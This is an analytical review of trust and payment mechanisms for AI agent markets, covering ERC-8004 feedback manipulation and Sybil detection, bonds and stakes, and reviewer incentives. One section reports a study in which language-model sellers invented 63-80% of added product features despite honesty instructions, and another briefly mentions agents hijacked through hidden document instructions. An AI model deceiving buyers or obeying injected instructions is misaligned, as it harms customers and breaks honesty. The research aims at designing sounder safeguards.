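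Supporters of the network point to what it has produced. MPost's *Decentralized AI In Action* reports that Chutes, a subnet that runs AI models for customers, has processed over 9.1 trillion tokens of text and serves 400,000 users. CVJ.CH mentions a language model with 72 billion parameters trained on the network. These examples show that miners can do substantial work, and Chutes' customers presumably find its service good enough to use. But neither example includes an error rate or a comparison with the same work done under a simpler payment system. Mark Basa, whose website Subnet.ai tracks the network, told MPost that some subnets had received millions in rewards and built very little.

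According to TechBullion's *TAO Institute Launches Subnet Risk Index (SRI)*, the index, launched in 2026, rates subnets for investors on their token rewards, market structure, economic sustainability and governance. It therefore does not supply the missing measure. A company that operates validators and miners helped to build it.

No known independent study has measured whether miners' work became more reliable under Bittensor's scoring. Because subnet owners can turn commit-reveal on or off, researchers could send a subnet the same hidden test questions before and after a change. They could then compare its error rates with those of similar subnets that kept their settings. They would have to mark the answers without using the validators' scores.

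## The ERC-8004 registries for AI agents

ERC-8004, a standard for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, lets almost anyone rate any agent for the price of a transaction fee, whereas influence over scores in Bittensor depends on stake. According to Singh (2026), the standard was written by people from the Ethereum Foundation, Google, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet. They proposed it in August 2025, and it went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. About four days later it was also running on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

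### Three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which the owner can sell, and records who owns it. The token points to a registration file, in which the owner describes the agent and lists the addresses where other programs can reach it. The owner can replace this file at any time. When the owner transfers the token, the registry clears the agent's payment address, but the agent's feedback stays under the same number. Someone who wants to exploit a good record can therefore buy an agent that already has one.

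The reputation registry holds the feedback. Each record contains the agent's number, the reviewer's blockchain address, a numerical value and up to two short labels, called tags, for what the value measures. It can also link to a file with a comment, a description of the task or a proof of payment. *Feedback #1* (2026), a page in a public explorer run by the blockchain company Quicknode, shows a rating of 80 from the day after the launch. The comment reads "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry" and doesn't mention a job. Another agent, number 1380 on Base, received two ratings of 100 from different addresses about two hours apart. Neither of the comments, also shown by Quicknode, describes any work. One praises ERC-8004 for strengthening trust in the agent's family of products, and the other says much the same.

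Any address can post feedback on an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators. The reviewer doesn't need to have hired the agent, and can later withdraw a rating but not erase it. A stricter draft published by Ethereum limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent to sign a permission for each reviewer. The current feedback function, as Quicknode documents it, has no field for such a permission. Requiring one would stop strangers from posting false complaints, but it would also let an agent turn away reviewers it expected to be critical. It would not stop owners from approving their own fake customers.

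The validation registry records independent checks. An agent asks a validator to examine a piece of work, perhaps by running the job again, and the validator posts a result between 0 and 100. This registry comes closest to the verification step on which the rest of the loop depends, but it was the only part missing from the launch. According to Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs*, it ran only on test networks in late April 2026.

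The standard also leaves penalties to other services. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension, notes that ERC-8004 has no slashing mechanism and suggests penalties that would follow an agent from one blockchain to another. Under the current standard, an agent with terrible feedback loses no deposit, and its owner can register another. On Ethereum, one transaction registered 182 agents.

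### Who has registered

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong of Imperial College London and five colleagues measured how people use the registries. They collected all registrations and feedback on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 agents and about 155,000 feedback records. They found no validation registry in operation on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
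|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents don't point to a registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, 83% have a valid file, but few of those files list a usable service. One stock description of a trading agent covers 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

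Some of the bulk registration was probably a platform registering agents for its users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Even so, the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are looking for work.

OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* covers only Ethereum, up to 9 June, and reports that 95% of agents had never received a review. This agrees with the figures above, in which about 5% of Ethereum's agents have feedback. Agents also rarely rated each other. A reader objected that agents might be working together off the blockchain and leaving few traces on it, and OB-David accepted this as a serious limitation.

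### Four conditions for a usable score

The reputation registry has no official score for an agent. To get a score, a program gives the contract a list of reviewers, and the contract returns the average of their ratings. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a delegator to rely on this average. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few hostile reviewers must not be able to move the average at will, each rating must come from a real interaction, and manipulating the score must cost more than the manipulator gains. They conclude that the registry meets none of these conditions.

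#### Comparable values

Reviewers use the value field for quality scores, yes-or-no answers, response times and sums of money. On Base, 764 values are above 100, and 730 of those carry the tag "revenues". Averaging only the ratings that share a tag can still mix scales. The 19 Ethereum records tagged "review" range from 3 to 100 with a median of 4, apparently because some reviewers score out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent rated 5 out of 5 by one reviewer and 90 out of 100 by another would average 47.5.

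An agent's score on one blockchain also doesn't predict its score on another. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.05. Reviewers on BNB Smart Chain mostly used tags such as "personality" and "knowledge", while those on Base focused on trust and financial risk, so the scores may differ partly because reviewers were judging different qualities.

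#### Robustness

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and an attacker wants to move the average to *τ*. A single new rating *v* does this if (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1) = *τ*, so the attacker needs

*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*.

The contract accepts values from −10^38 to 10^38. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 from an attacker would have reduced that average to zero.

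Restricting ratings to between 0 and 100 prevents this, but the attacker can post several. After *k* ratings of 100, the average is (*nm* + 100*k*)/(*n* + *k*). Requiring this to reach *τ* and solving for *k* gives

*k* ≥ *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*).

An agent with 20 ratings that average 85 would need 20 × 5/10 = 10 top ratings to raise its average to 90, while an agent with two ratings and the same average would need one. Few agents have many ratings, and the median agent on each blockchain needs one top rating to reach a threshold of 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, need five or fewer. The calculation covers only tags that seem to use a scale of 0 to 100.

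By the same arithmetic, sabotage takes even fewer false ratings. If a good rival has 20 ratings averaging 95, two ratings of zero bring its average below 90, to 86.4. Lifting a mediocre agent above 90 takes ten false ratings.

#### Real interactions

In the online labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, employers could rate a worker only after a completed transaction. ERC-8004 has no such rule, and its proof-of-payment field is optional. Records with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task make up 98.7% of the total on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain.

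Some reviewers may have paid for work without attaching proof. To test this on Base, Xiong and colleagues looked for any payment by each reviewer in the form used by x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request with a digital dollar called USDC. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made one, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The researchers call this count generous because it includes payments to anyone. That is true for x402 payments from the reviewer's own address, but the count would miss customers who paid from another wallet, by card or in another currency, as well as anyone who used a free service.

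#### The cost of manipulation

The median cost of posting one record was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent needs one top rating to pass 90, so these are also the median costs of doing so. They exclude the small cost of setting up a new wallet.

The researchers estimated the gain using the payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with traceable payments, the median total received during the study was $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a fake rating. The figure excludes payments through escrow and to wallets that several agents share, so the amounts at stake may be larger.

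The gain from a fake rating is the extra business it brings, so comparing its cost with the agent's total receipts overstates the return. Even so, a $0.0027 rating pays for itself if it increases receipts of $0.70 by just 0.4%, ignoring the cost of doing the extra work. The reviewer also has nothing to lose, having posted no bond and needing no good reputation.

Nobody has shown that these ratings affect which agents get hired. Xiong and colleagues write that the scores "gate real money", but they have no data on whether any delegator consulted a score before choosing an agent, or took work away from an agent whose score fell. They leave the effects of manipulation to later research. OB-David found that more active agents on Ethereum tended to have better reputations, but thinks this is likely because busier agents have more chances to collect feedback.

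### Reviewers with the same funder

An owner who can't rate their own agent can open new wallets and rate it from those. A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, and the ledger permanently records who sent it. Xiong and colleagues used these first payments to look for Sybil identities. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also joined groups across blockchains when the same funder appeared on more than one. They left out funding by smart contracts, since many unrelated people use the same contract.

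They then deleted all feedback from the wallets this method flagged and recalculated each agent's score.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with any flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

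Removing feedback from flagged reviewers left 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base with no feedback. Among agents that still had some, the effect on scores varied by chain. On Ethereum, the median agent's score fell by 11 points, so flagged reviewers had been inflating it. The median agent's score rose by about 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed on Base.

#### Could they be customers of one exchange?

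Most people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which pays many customers from the same wallet. Two strangers who withdraw from the same exchange wallet and later review agents would share a first funder, so the method would flag both. An exchange's wallet is often an ordinary account rather than a smart contract, and Xiong and colleagues describe no step that removes such wallets. Tracing funds back through several wallets makes accidental links more likely because it can connect people who never used the same exchange wallet directly. Platforms that set up wallets for their users could cause the same problem.

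This matters more on some blockchains than on others. The evidence of coordination is strong on BNB Smart Chain, where a single funder links 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all feedback on the chain. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of cases and posted 6,295 records in their busiest 24 hours. The roughly 25 other flagged reviewers there wrote an average of about 260 ratings each. Even if these wallets had separate owners, ordinary customers would be unlikely to write so many.

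The evidence on Ethereum is less clear. One group looks plainly coordinated. Its nine reviewers wrote 90 ratings of just three agents, nearly all with a score of 100. But flagged reviewers averaged fewer than three records each, while unflagged reviewers averaged about eleven. Either throwaway wallets or real people who withdrew money from the same exchange and left a rating or two would produce this pattern.

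Base has the most feedback, but its figure is also the most doubtful. Coinbase developed the blockchain, so a large share of Base's users may have received their first funds from that exchange. Flagged reviewers on Base also seem to have behaved much like unflagged ones. They wrote similar numbers of ratings, about 41 each compared with 32, and gave similar scores to the agents that both groups had rated.

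The few Base records with a proof of payment raise a further doubt about the method, which flags 713 of the 770. The researchers conclude that a claimed proof is worthless, because reviewers can write anything in the field. But they also traced 668 of the 770 records to real payments into the escrow of a marketplace system called the Agent Commerce Protocol, so at least 611 flagged records must refer to a real payment. Either owners were paying their own agents to make the reviews look genuine, or the method flagged paying customers.

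The method would apparently miss the clearest fakes on Base. One operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one of the wallets then became permanently inactive. The researchers found this ring by studying behaviour, because their funding rule ignores wallets funded by a smart contract.

The percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers with a common funder, some of whom are certainly fakes. To make them more informative, the researchers could remove known exchange wallets and count again, though this would also miss any fraudster who funds each fake through an exchange. They could also apply the method to random wallets that never posted a review. If 85% of those on Base also had a common funder, a rate of 90.6% among reviewers would be only weak evidence of fakes.

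The case against the scores would hold without these percentages. Even if every reviewer so far had been honest, ratings would still use mixed scales, require no proof that a job took place, and cost a fraction of a cent to post on Base.

### What the designers left to others

The designers never intended the raw average to serve as a trust score. In the first draft of the standard, *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) expected separate services to calculate scores, audit agents and insure their customers. The later draft from Ethereum acknowledges that Sybil attacks remain possible and describes the standard's contribution as making feedback public in a common format. It relies on other companies to work out which reviewers to trust, and warns against averaging everyone's ratings.

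Leaving scoring to outside services is reasonable because several can compete using the same public record, and a mistake in one formula doesn't damage the underlying data. But these services can only select from the feedback that exists. On Base, a service that accepted feedback only from reviewers with a history of x402 payments would discard about 95% of the records.

A few services have started to filter the feedback. Quicknode's explorer calculates its own score using only values between 0 and 100 whose tags suggest they are ratings. This filters out revenues and response times, but a suitably tagged rating of 100 from a fake wallet would still count in full. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) describes a stricter service, which counts only reviews that follow a fixed format and come from reviewers on its own trusted list. Fake wallets can't easily get onto such a list,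 but delegators have to trust whoever maintains it, much as they would trust the operator of an ordinary marketplace.

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version of the standard:

- Define one test of whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it from search tools.
- Give every tag a fixed unit and range, and reserve one tag for an overall rating.
- Replace the plain average with a median or similar measure, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. On Base, a single reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
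- Require feedback to refer to a payment or task that others can verify.
- Make influence over a score more expensive as more money depends on it, for instance with a stake that a dishonest reviewer can lose.
- Group reviewers by common funding or verified identity, and cap the influence of each group.

The researchers sent their findings to the standard's designers and revised the paper after hearing back. They did not build or test the proposed changes, and some would do little on their own. For example, a median is much harder to move than an average when an agent has hundreds of ratings, but agents with feedback on Base have about four ratings each on average. Five fake ratings are enough to control the median of an agent with four honest ones, and would cost less than 1.5 cents.

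Requiring a payment would help more, although an owner could pay their own agent and get most of the money back. If a marketplace kept 10% of each payment, a fake review backed by a $1 payment would cost about ten cents. That is nearly 40 times the present cost on Base, but still cheap for an agent competing for a $500 contract. The cap on reviewers with a common funder would make it harder to produce fake reviews in bulk, but it would also treat thousands of an exchange's customers as one person unless exchange wallets were exempt.

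### Limiting the loss instead of finding the fakes

A delegator that relies on a public score can lose any amount to an agent that has faked its score. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that caps this loss without having to identify fake accounts. The system replaces the public score with a network of links, each recording how much money one agent is willing to risk on another.

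Suppose A and C are honest, B is not, and A and C are each willing to risk $10 on B. B creates four more identities and declares that they trust each other with $1,000. A payment from any honest agent to any of these five accounts must pass through one of the two $10 links, so honest agents can have at most $20 at risk with B's whole group, no matter how many identities B creates.

To pay a seller, the buyer finds a chain of links between them in which every link has enough unused trust to cover the payment. A smart contract checks the chain, transfers the money and reserves that amount of trust on every link. The contract releases the reserved trust for other payments if the buyer is satisfied or gives neutral feedback, and removes it permanently if the buyer complains. When B takes $15 and delivers nothing, only $5 of trust in its group remains. This also moves future work away from B,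 since nobody can send it more than $5 at a time through the network.

A malicious buyer could misuse complaints by paying a seller through a chain of honest agents and then complaining, which destroys trust along the whole chain. Zhang and colleagues limit this by requiring the buyer to pay honest agents and approve their work before it has any trust of its own to use. They also limit the length of chains. With a limit of four links, each dollar that an attacker has paid to honest agents can destroy at most three dollars of trust between them. An attacker with enough money can still considerably damage a competitor's connections.

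The ceiling on theft depends on how much trust honest agents have extended. An agent that earns more trust through good work can later steal more, so the system restricts build-then-defect but does not prevent it. The network starts with a set of accounts, called TrustRoots, which the designers assume to be honest, and a new seller pays one of them for its first incoming link. An open market with this system would therefore still depend on a small group that everyone trusts.

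Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on artificial data and on a network derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. Losses stayed within the ceiling with up to 10,000 fake identities. Since the ceiling follows mathematically from the payment rule, this result mainly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly.

It cost between $0.04 and $0.21 to approve a common payment, which would be a minor expense on a $50 job. But a typical paid agent on Base received only $0.70 in traceable payments over the whole study period, so approval would have taken between 6% and 30% of that income even if all the money had arrived in one payment.

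### OKX's marketplace

The cryptocurrency exchange OKX runs a market in which the operator has more control. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) reports that a test version opened on 30 June 2026. Owners list their agents and set prices. The agents build reputations as they work, and can also post jobs for other agents. Payment for complex jobs stays in escrow until the agent delivers, while standard services are paid instantly for each request.

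Accounts differ on how much of this was ready. Blockport's *OKX launches Agent Payments Protocol for AI payments* says escrow and dispute resolution were still under development when OKX launched the payment system for its agents. *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*, a press article about the marketplace, also describes both as coming soon. OKX is not known to have published figures on failed jobs, disputes, refunds or agents that lost work after poor results.

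Even a working escrow might rarely have been used in the first months. According to the same press article, early demand was mostly for small automated services, such as market data and risk checks before a transaction. Under the rules The Block describes, such standardised services qualify for instant payment, so the agent would be paid before anyone judged the work.

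## Whether a bond can replace a lasting identity

On ERC-8004, an owner can escape an agent's bad record by paying to register the agent again. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how easily replaced names harm a community of strangers. They concluded that newcomers have to either accept bad treatment or pay an entry fee. Most proposals for AI agents favor a bond, which an honest newcomer gets back.

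### Why free names are costly

Friedman and Resnick model a large population whose members meet in random pairs each round. Each member either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fixed share of members leaves and newcomers take their places. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is using it.

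When names are permanent, members can deter cheating by cheating for one round against anyone who has just cheated without cause. The offender gains 1 and then loses 2 in the next round. If new names are free, the offender can avoid that loss by returning as a newcomer.

The population could punish everyone after any offence. In theory this stops anyone from cheating, but a single mistake or one malicious member ends cooperation for everyone. Shorter collective punishments also fail, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

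A more durable solution is a system of dues, in which established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it and are then accepted as equals. Anyone who drops a name has to go through this again. If a tenth of the members leave each round and mistakes are rare, established members need to cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time. The population then loses about 5% of what full cooperation would produce.

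Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. An established name must be worth enough that nobody wants to trade it for a new one, and transferring value from newcomers to established members creates this difference with the least overall loss. By this reasoning, paying new agents less for normal work is more efficient than giving them only trivial jobs, which wastes the abilities of the good ones.

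An entry fee collects the dues in money, but it works badly when members differ in wealth. In one example, money matters a hundred times less to rich members than to poor ones. Cheating once gains a member 1 unit of benefit, so only a fee of at least 100 deters a rich member. A poor member expects to gain only about 10 during its whole stay, so it would not pay that much. A fee low enough for the poor to join would let the rich profit by cheating and re-entering.

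A bond costs honest members less than a fee, but somebody has to decide when a member forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees because a fee requires no central judge, and many internet users distrusted such authorities.

They preferred a solution in which a trusted intermediary checks each person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per community. The intermediary uses a blind signature, a cryptographic method for signing a message without seeing it, so it never learns which pseudonym belongs to whom. Members then treat anyone without a certificate as a cheat. This restores nearly full cooperation and preserves privacy, but it requires an official identity at the start. For AI agents, that identity would have to be the owner's, and an owner that can cheaply set up new companies could get a certificate for each.

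### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

The gain from cheating in that model never changes. In the model that Gatta and colleagues build, it grows with the agent's reputation.

An agent's record has a score *F* and a maturity *M*, which measures how much evidence supports the score. Both lie between 0 and 1. Together they determine *v*, the value of the business customers entrust to the agent each period. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each dollar of *v*. A cheat takes a larger share *θ* of *v* once, then pays *R* to return to the market with a poor record.

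The agent also deposits a stake of *k* dollars for each dollar of business and loses it if it cheats. Keeping a dollar locked up costs *a* per period, and the agent values a dollar next period at *β* dollars today. Its temptation to cheat is

Δ = (*θ* − *k* − *f*)*v* + *akv* − *R* + *β*V(new) − [*β*V(old) − *c*].

V(new) and V(old) are the future values of the restarted and current identities, and *c* is the cost of doing good work. The agent cheats when Δ is positive. A better reputation increases both what the agent can steal now and V(old), so it could raise or lower Δ.

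The answer is clearest when reputations change very slowly. An honest agent then earns *fv* in every period, which is worth *fv*/(1 − *β*) today, while a cheat gets *θv* once. With a stake included, a better reputation makes cheating more attractive when

*θ* − *k* > (*f* − *ak*)/(1 − *β*).

If the inequality is reversed, a better reputation strengthens discipline. The values in one of the paper's simulations illustrate both cases. A cheat can take 70% of the business, the honest fee is 6%, *β* is 0.9 and locking up a dollar costs 3 cents per period. Suppose the largest agent handles $10,000 per period. At the same proportions, restarting costs $500 and a new identity attracts $100 of business.

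| Stake | Business per period | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $1,200 | $954 |
| None | $8,000 | $4,800 | $5,154 |
| 30% | $2,000 | $1,020 | $346 |
| 30% | $8,000 | $4,080 | $2,746 |

Without a stake, the agent is better off honest while it is small and better off cheating once it handles more than about $4,460. This leads to build-then-defect even if the agent never planned it. With a 30% stake, honesty always pays more, and its advantage rises from $674 to $1,334 as the agent's business grows.

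These figures favour the bond because an agent that cheats in the model always loses it. That is plausible if the agent runs off with a customer's money, but less so if it quietly does poor work. If an agent with a 30% stake loses it only one time in four when it cheats, and nothing else changes, cheating at $8,000 is worth $4,546, which is more than honesty. The agent then starts to cheat at about $3,950, sooner than it would with no stake.

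The bond backfires here because each dollar locked up costs an honest agent 3 cents per period, or 30 cents in present value, but costs a cheat only 25 cents on average. In this setting a bond helps only if the chance of losing it is greater than *a*/(1 − *β*).

The cost of locking up money can weaken a bond even when detection is certain. In another simulation, *β* is 0.95 and *a* is 7.5 cents, so an extra dollar of stake takes $1 from a cheat and $1.50 from an honest agent. Gatta and colleagues show that, with very slow updates, the extra stake still doesn't make cheating worthwhile for any previously honest agent if *a* is smaller than *f*, because honest income is then already worth more than everything the agent could steal. If the stake becomes so large that locking it up costs more than the fee, honest work loses money and the guarantee no longer holds.

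A larger stake can also lower the quality of honest work. In the 30% example, the cost of the stake reduces an honest agent's earnings from 6 cents to 5.1 cents per dollar of business. Better work attracts more business, but the agent now earns less on each dollar of it and so has less reason to invest in quality. Gatta and colleagues prove that if agents always stay honest, effort never rises with the stake and may fall. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

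The model also shows why a lasting identity may do little by itself to deter cheating. Suppose an agent with a score of 0.95 cheats and keeps its name, and the new result counts for 10% of the score. The score falls to 0.855, and the agent loses only about 5% of its business under the demand formula in the simulations. If it were forced to restart, it would lose nearly all its business. A permanent name therefore deters cheating only if one serious offence can ruin the agent's record.

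Gatta and colleagues did not fit the model to market data. When they let reputations change faster in simulations, the simple rule for whether temptation rises or falls began to fail for some agents. Their result still suggests reducing *θ*, for example through escrow, as an alternative to larger bonds. With the values in the table, an agent that can take less than 60% of the business in its hands has no reason to cheat, even without a stake.

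### Penalties when nobody can check the answer

A platform can't confiscate a bond for a false statement unless it finds out the statement is false. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies online shops in which language models write the product listings. The platform doesn't know whether a jacket listed as waterproof really is. It sees only customer complaints, some of which are mistaken.

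Their penalty reduces a seller's reputation score, and with it the seller's sales. No money changes hands. If *r* is the seller's current reputation and *D* the share of customers who complain, the reduction is

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*).

The allowance *τ* protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints, and *c* sets the overall severity. The term *λr* raises the penalty for trusted sellers because their customers are less suspicious, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. In the experiments, *τ* was 7.5% and *λ* was 3.6. A seller lost nothing if 7% of customers complained. If 20% complained, a seller with a perfect reputation would lose 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation near zero.

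The platform uses the sellers with the fewest complaints to estimate the normal rate of mistaken complaints. This works only if enough sellers are nearly honest. The platform can't estimate how much less often customers question trusted sellers, so Yang and colleagues assumed a value for *λ*.

The researchers built simulated markets from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, with 30 sellers in each market. They tested Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, all old models by 2026. Each seller saw some of a product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. Under competitive pressure, between 63% and 80% of the features that sellers added were false, despite instructions to be honest.

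Honest sellers kept all of their sales under this penalty, compared with 91% under a constant penalty and 89% under the same formula without the allowance. The penalty also protected buyers through selection, by moving sales away from dishonest sellers.

The evidence for discipline is much weaker. Yang and colleagues compared four versions of the market:

| Version | Penalty | Extra text for the seller | Effect on false claims |
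|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | None | Baseline |
| B | No | General advice to reflect | Almost none |
| C | Yes | General advice to reflect | Almost none |
| D | Yes | Reminder about reputation and sales | Large fall |

In version D, a seller whose score fell received a reminder to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider anything that might have reduced them. The reminder did not mention honesty. When it stayed in the seller's memory, the share of false claims was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than in version B for the two models that lied most, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two. When it did not stay in memory, sellers started lying again as soon as their scores recovered.

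Yang and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that the models became honest out of self-interest. Losing reputation and sales changed almost nothing in version C, and when the reminder appeared in every round, sellers became more honest even where lying carried no penalty. The wording of the reminder may therefore have mattered more than the loss, with the penalty mainly determining when the reminder appeared. An owner who loses sales would have a reason to add such a reminder, but the experiment had no owners who could change a seller's instructions.

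The allowance also lets a careful liar keep its complaints just below *τ*. Models told to do this lied too much and incurred the penalty. Yang and colleagues calculate that a perfectly rational seller would mislead about 2.3% of buyers without any loss, or 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complained. As the share of misled buyers who complain approaches the rate of mistaken complaints, the penalty stops working. The simulations also don't let a seller with a ruined score open a new account.

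### What an adequate bond costs

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a blockchain system for agents with different owners and try to calculate how large the agents' bonds should be. To find the minimum bond for a high-risk task, they divide the value of the whole project by the chance of detecting misconduct and by the share of the bond that a cheating agent loses. With their middle estimates, the minimum is about 3.76 times the project's value, so an agent would have to deposit about $376,000 for one high-risk task in a $100,000 project.

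The stake in the previous model was much smaller, at 30%, because a cheat there forfeited all of it and also lost its future income. In a worked example in *AgentCity*, an agent loses only 33% of its stake per offence. If the formula uses the same share, the implied detection rate is about 80%, and taking the full stake would reduce the deposit to about $124,000. But an honest agent would then lose its whole deposit after one mistaken verdict.

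The formula also assumes that a cheating agent can gain the value of the whole project. Elsewhere, Ruan and Zhang calculate the stake from the budget for a single task. If eight tasks share the $100,000 equally, each pays $12,500 and would need a stake of only $47,000. That stake is enough if an agent can gain no more than its own fee, but not if one corrupted task lets it take money from the whole project.

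Whether an agent can afford the larger stake depends mostly on how long the money stays locked up. Ruan and Zhang assume eight hours at 10% annual interest, so locking up the stake costs $34. But customers often take longer than that to discover a mistake, and the bond is useful only while the contract holds it.

| Time locked up | Cost at 10% annual interest | Cost at 40% annual interest |
|---|---|---|
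| 8 hours | $34 | $137 |
| 30 days | $3,090 | $12,360 |

An owner that borrows at 40% would spend almost the entire $12,500 fee on interest for a 30-day bond. Even at low interest rates, the owner has to raise $376,000 first, and Ruan and Zhang concede that such sums are prohibitive for small operators. Their market would therefore favour agents whose owners have cheap capital, which are not necessarily the most reliable agents. Friedman and Resnick found a similar problem with entry fees.

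An honest agent may lose more money to failed tasks than to interest. The worked example assumes that 5% of tasks fail and lead to slashing. With a $376,000 stake, an agent would lose about $6,200 per task on average, or half its fee. Ruan and Zhang leave this cost out of their condition for an agent to rationally accept a job.

*AgentCity* also requires a deposit of 1,000 units for each new identity, worth $250 at the exchange rate in its examples. An owner with 50 fake agents would have to lock up $12,500. But if the owner can withdraw the money later, the only cost is the forgone interest, about $1,250 a year at 10%. A refundable deposit therefore discourages fake identities less than a fee of the same size.

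### Pooled stakes

*AgentCity* lets agents pool money to meet the minimum stake. If ten agents each contribute $37,600, they can cover a $376,000 task that none could afford alone. This lowers the barrier for small operators but also weakens the deterrent.

Suppose one member cheats and the contract takes 33% of the pool, about $124,000. The pool divides losses according to contributions, so the cheat loses only $12,400 and the other nine members pay the rest. If cheating gained it anything close to the project's $100,000, the penalty would be small by comparison. Ruan and Zhang write that the agent at fault would bear most of the loss, but under their rule this happens only if that agent supplied most of the money, in which case the pool did little to help it.

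Sharing losses gives the other members a reason to screen and watch each other, as a surety screens and watches a construction firm, but the design does little to help them do so. A manager runs the pool and may admit unreliable agents, and the pool has no performance record that customers could check. Ruan and Zhang suggest adding one later. They also warn that several members could fail on the same project at once, which is more likely if they all use the same language model.

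A better rule would take the offender's own contribution first and charge the other members only for the remainder. In the example, the offender would lose its full $37,600, which is three times as much as before but still far less than $100,000. The pool would therefore need to screen members carefully before accepting their money.

### Why a checker might not check

Somebody has to decide whether an agent loses its bond, however large the bond is. For some tasks, *AgentCity* has several agents do the same work and compares their results. For others, a human reviewer decides, earning 50 units, about $12.50, for each review. An agent loses the same amount from its stake if it fails to submit its result within five minutes.

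The reviewer's pay doesn't depend on reaching the right verdict. Ruan and Zhang intend it to encourage prompt reviews, but the quickest way to finish a review is to approve the work without reading it. An agent that stands to lose $124,000 could also offer a reviewer far more than $12.50.

Suppose a careful review takes $10 worth of the reviewer's time and 5% of the work is bad. A reviewer who approves everything saves $10 per job and is right 95% of the time. If a second auditor rechecks one job in ten, the reviewer gets caught once in 200 jobs on average. To make careful review worthwhile, the penalty for a wrong approval has to exceed $2,000, or 160 times the fee. If agents improve until only 1% of their work is bad, the penalty has to exceed $10,000. Checkers therefore have less reason to check when agents behave well, which could let agents start cheating again.

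Adding jobs with known errors makes careful checking worthwhile at a much lower penalty. If one job in ten contains a planted error, a reviewer who approves everything gets caught about once in ten jobs, so a penalty of just over $100 is enough. Spot checks in volunteer computing work the same way. The method works for contract summaries, where someone can alter a date or leave out a clause, but it is harder to use for original research because nobody knows what a realistic error would look like.

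When the correct answer isn't known, the system may have to treat a verdict as wrong if it differs from the majority. Slashing auditors' bonds on this basis discourages random answers but, as on Bittensor, it also rewards copying and penalises anyone who finds an error the others missed.

Whoever receives the slashed money may have the opposite bias. *AgentCity* sends half of it to a common treasury and half to an insurance fund for honest agents that suffer losses. In its example economy, slashed stakes provide about 61% of the treasury's income, but the treasury still runs a deficit because it also pays bonuses to agents with good reputations. The treasury's managers would therefore have a financial reason to find more misconduct.

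### Agents that don't want money, and owners who do

A bond deters only people who care about losing it. Friedman and Resnick include malicious members who want to harm others in their model, and no affordable fee would stop all of them. An AI agent could be equally hard to deter if its goal has nothing to do with profit, or if an attacker takes control of it by hiding instructions in a document, since the attacker would be risking someone else's deposit.

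Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that even an agent told to maximise sales may not respond to a loss unless its instructions draw attention to the loss. This is another reason for a bond to work through the agent's owner, who can limit the agent's spending or shut it down even if money doesn't affect its behaviour.

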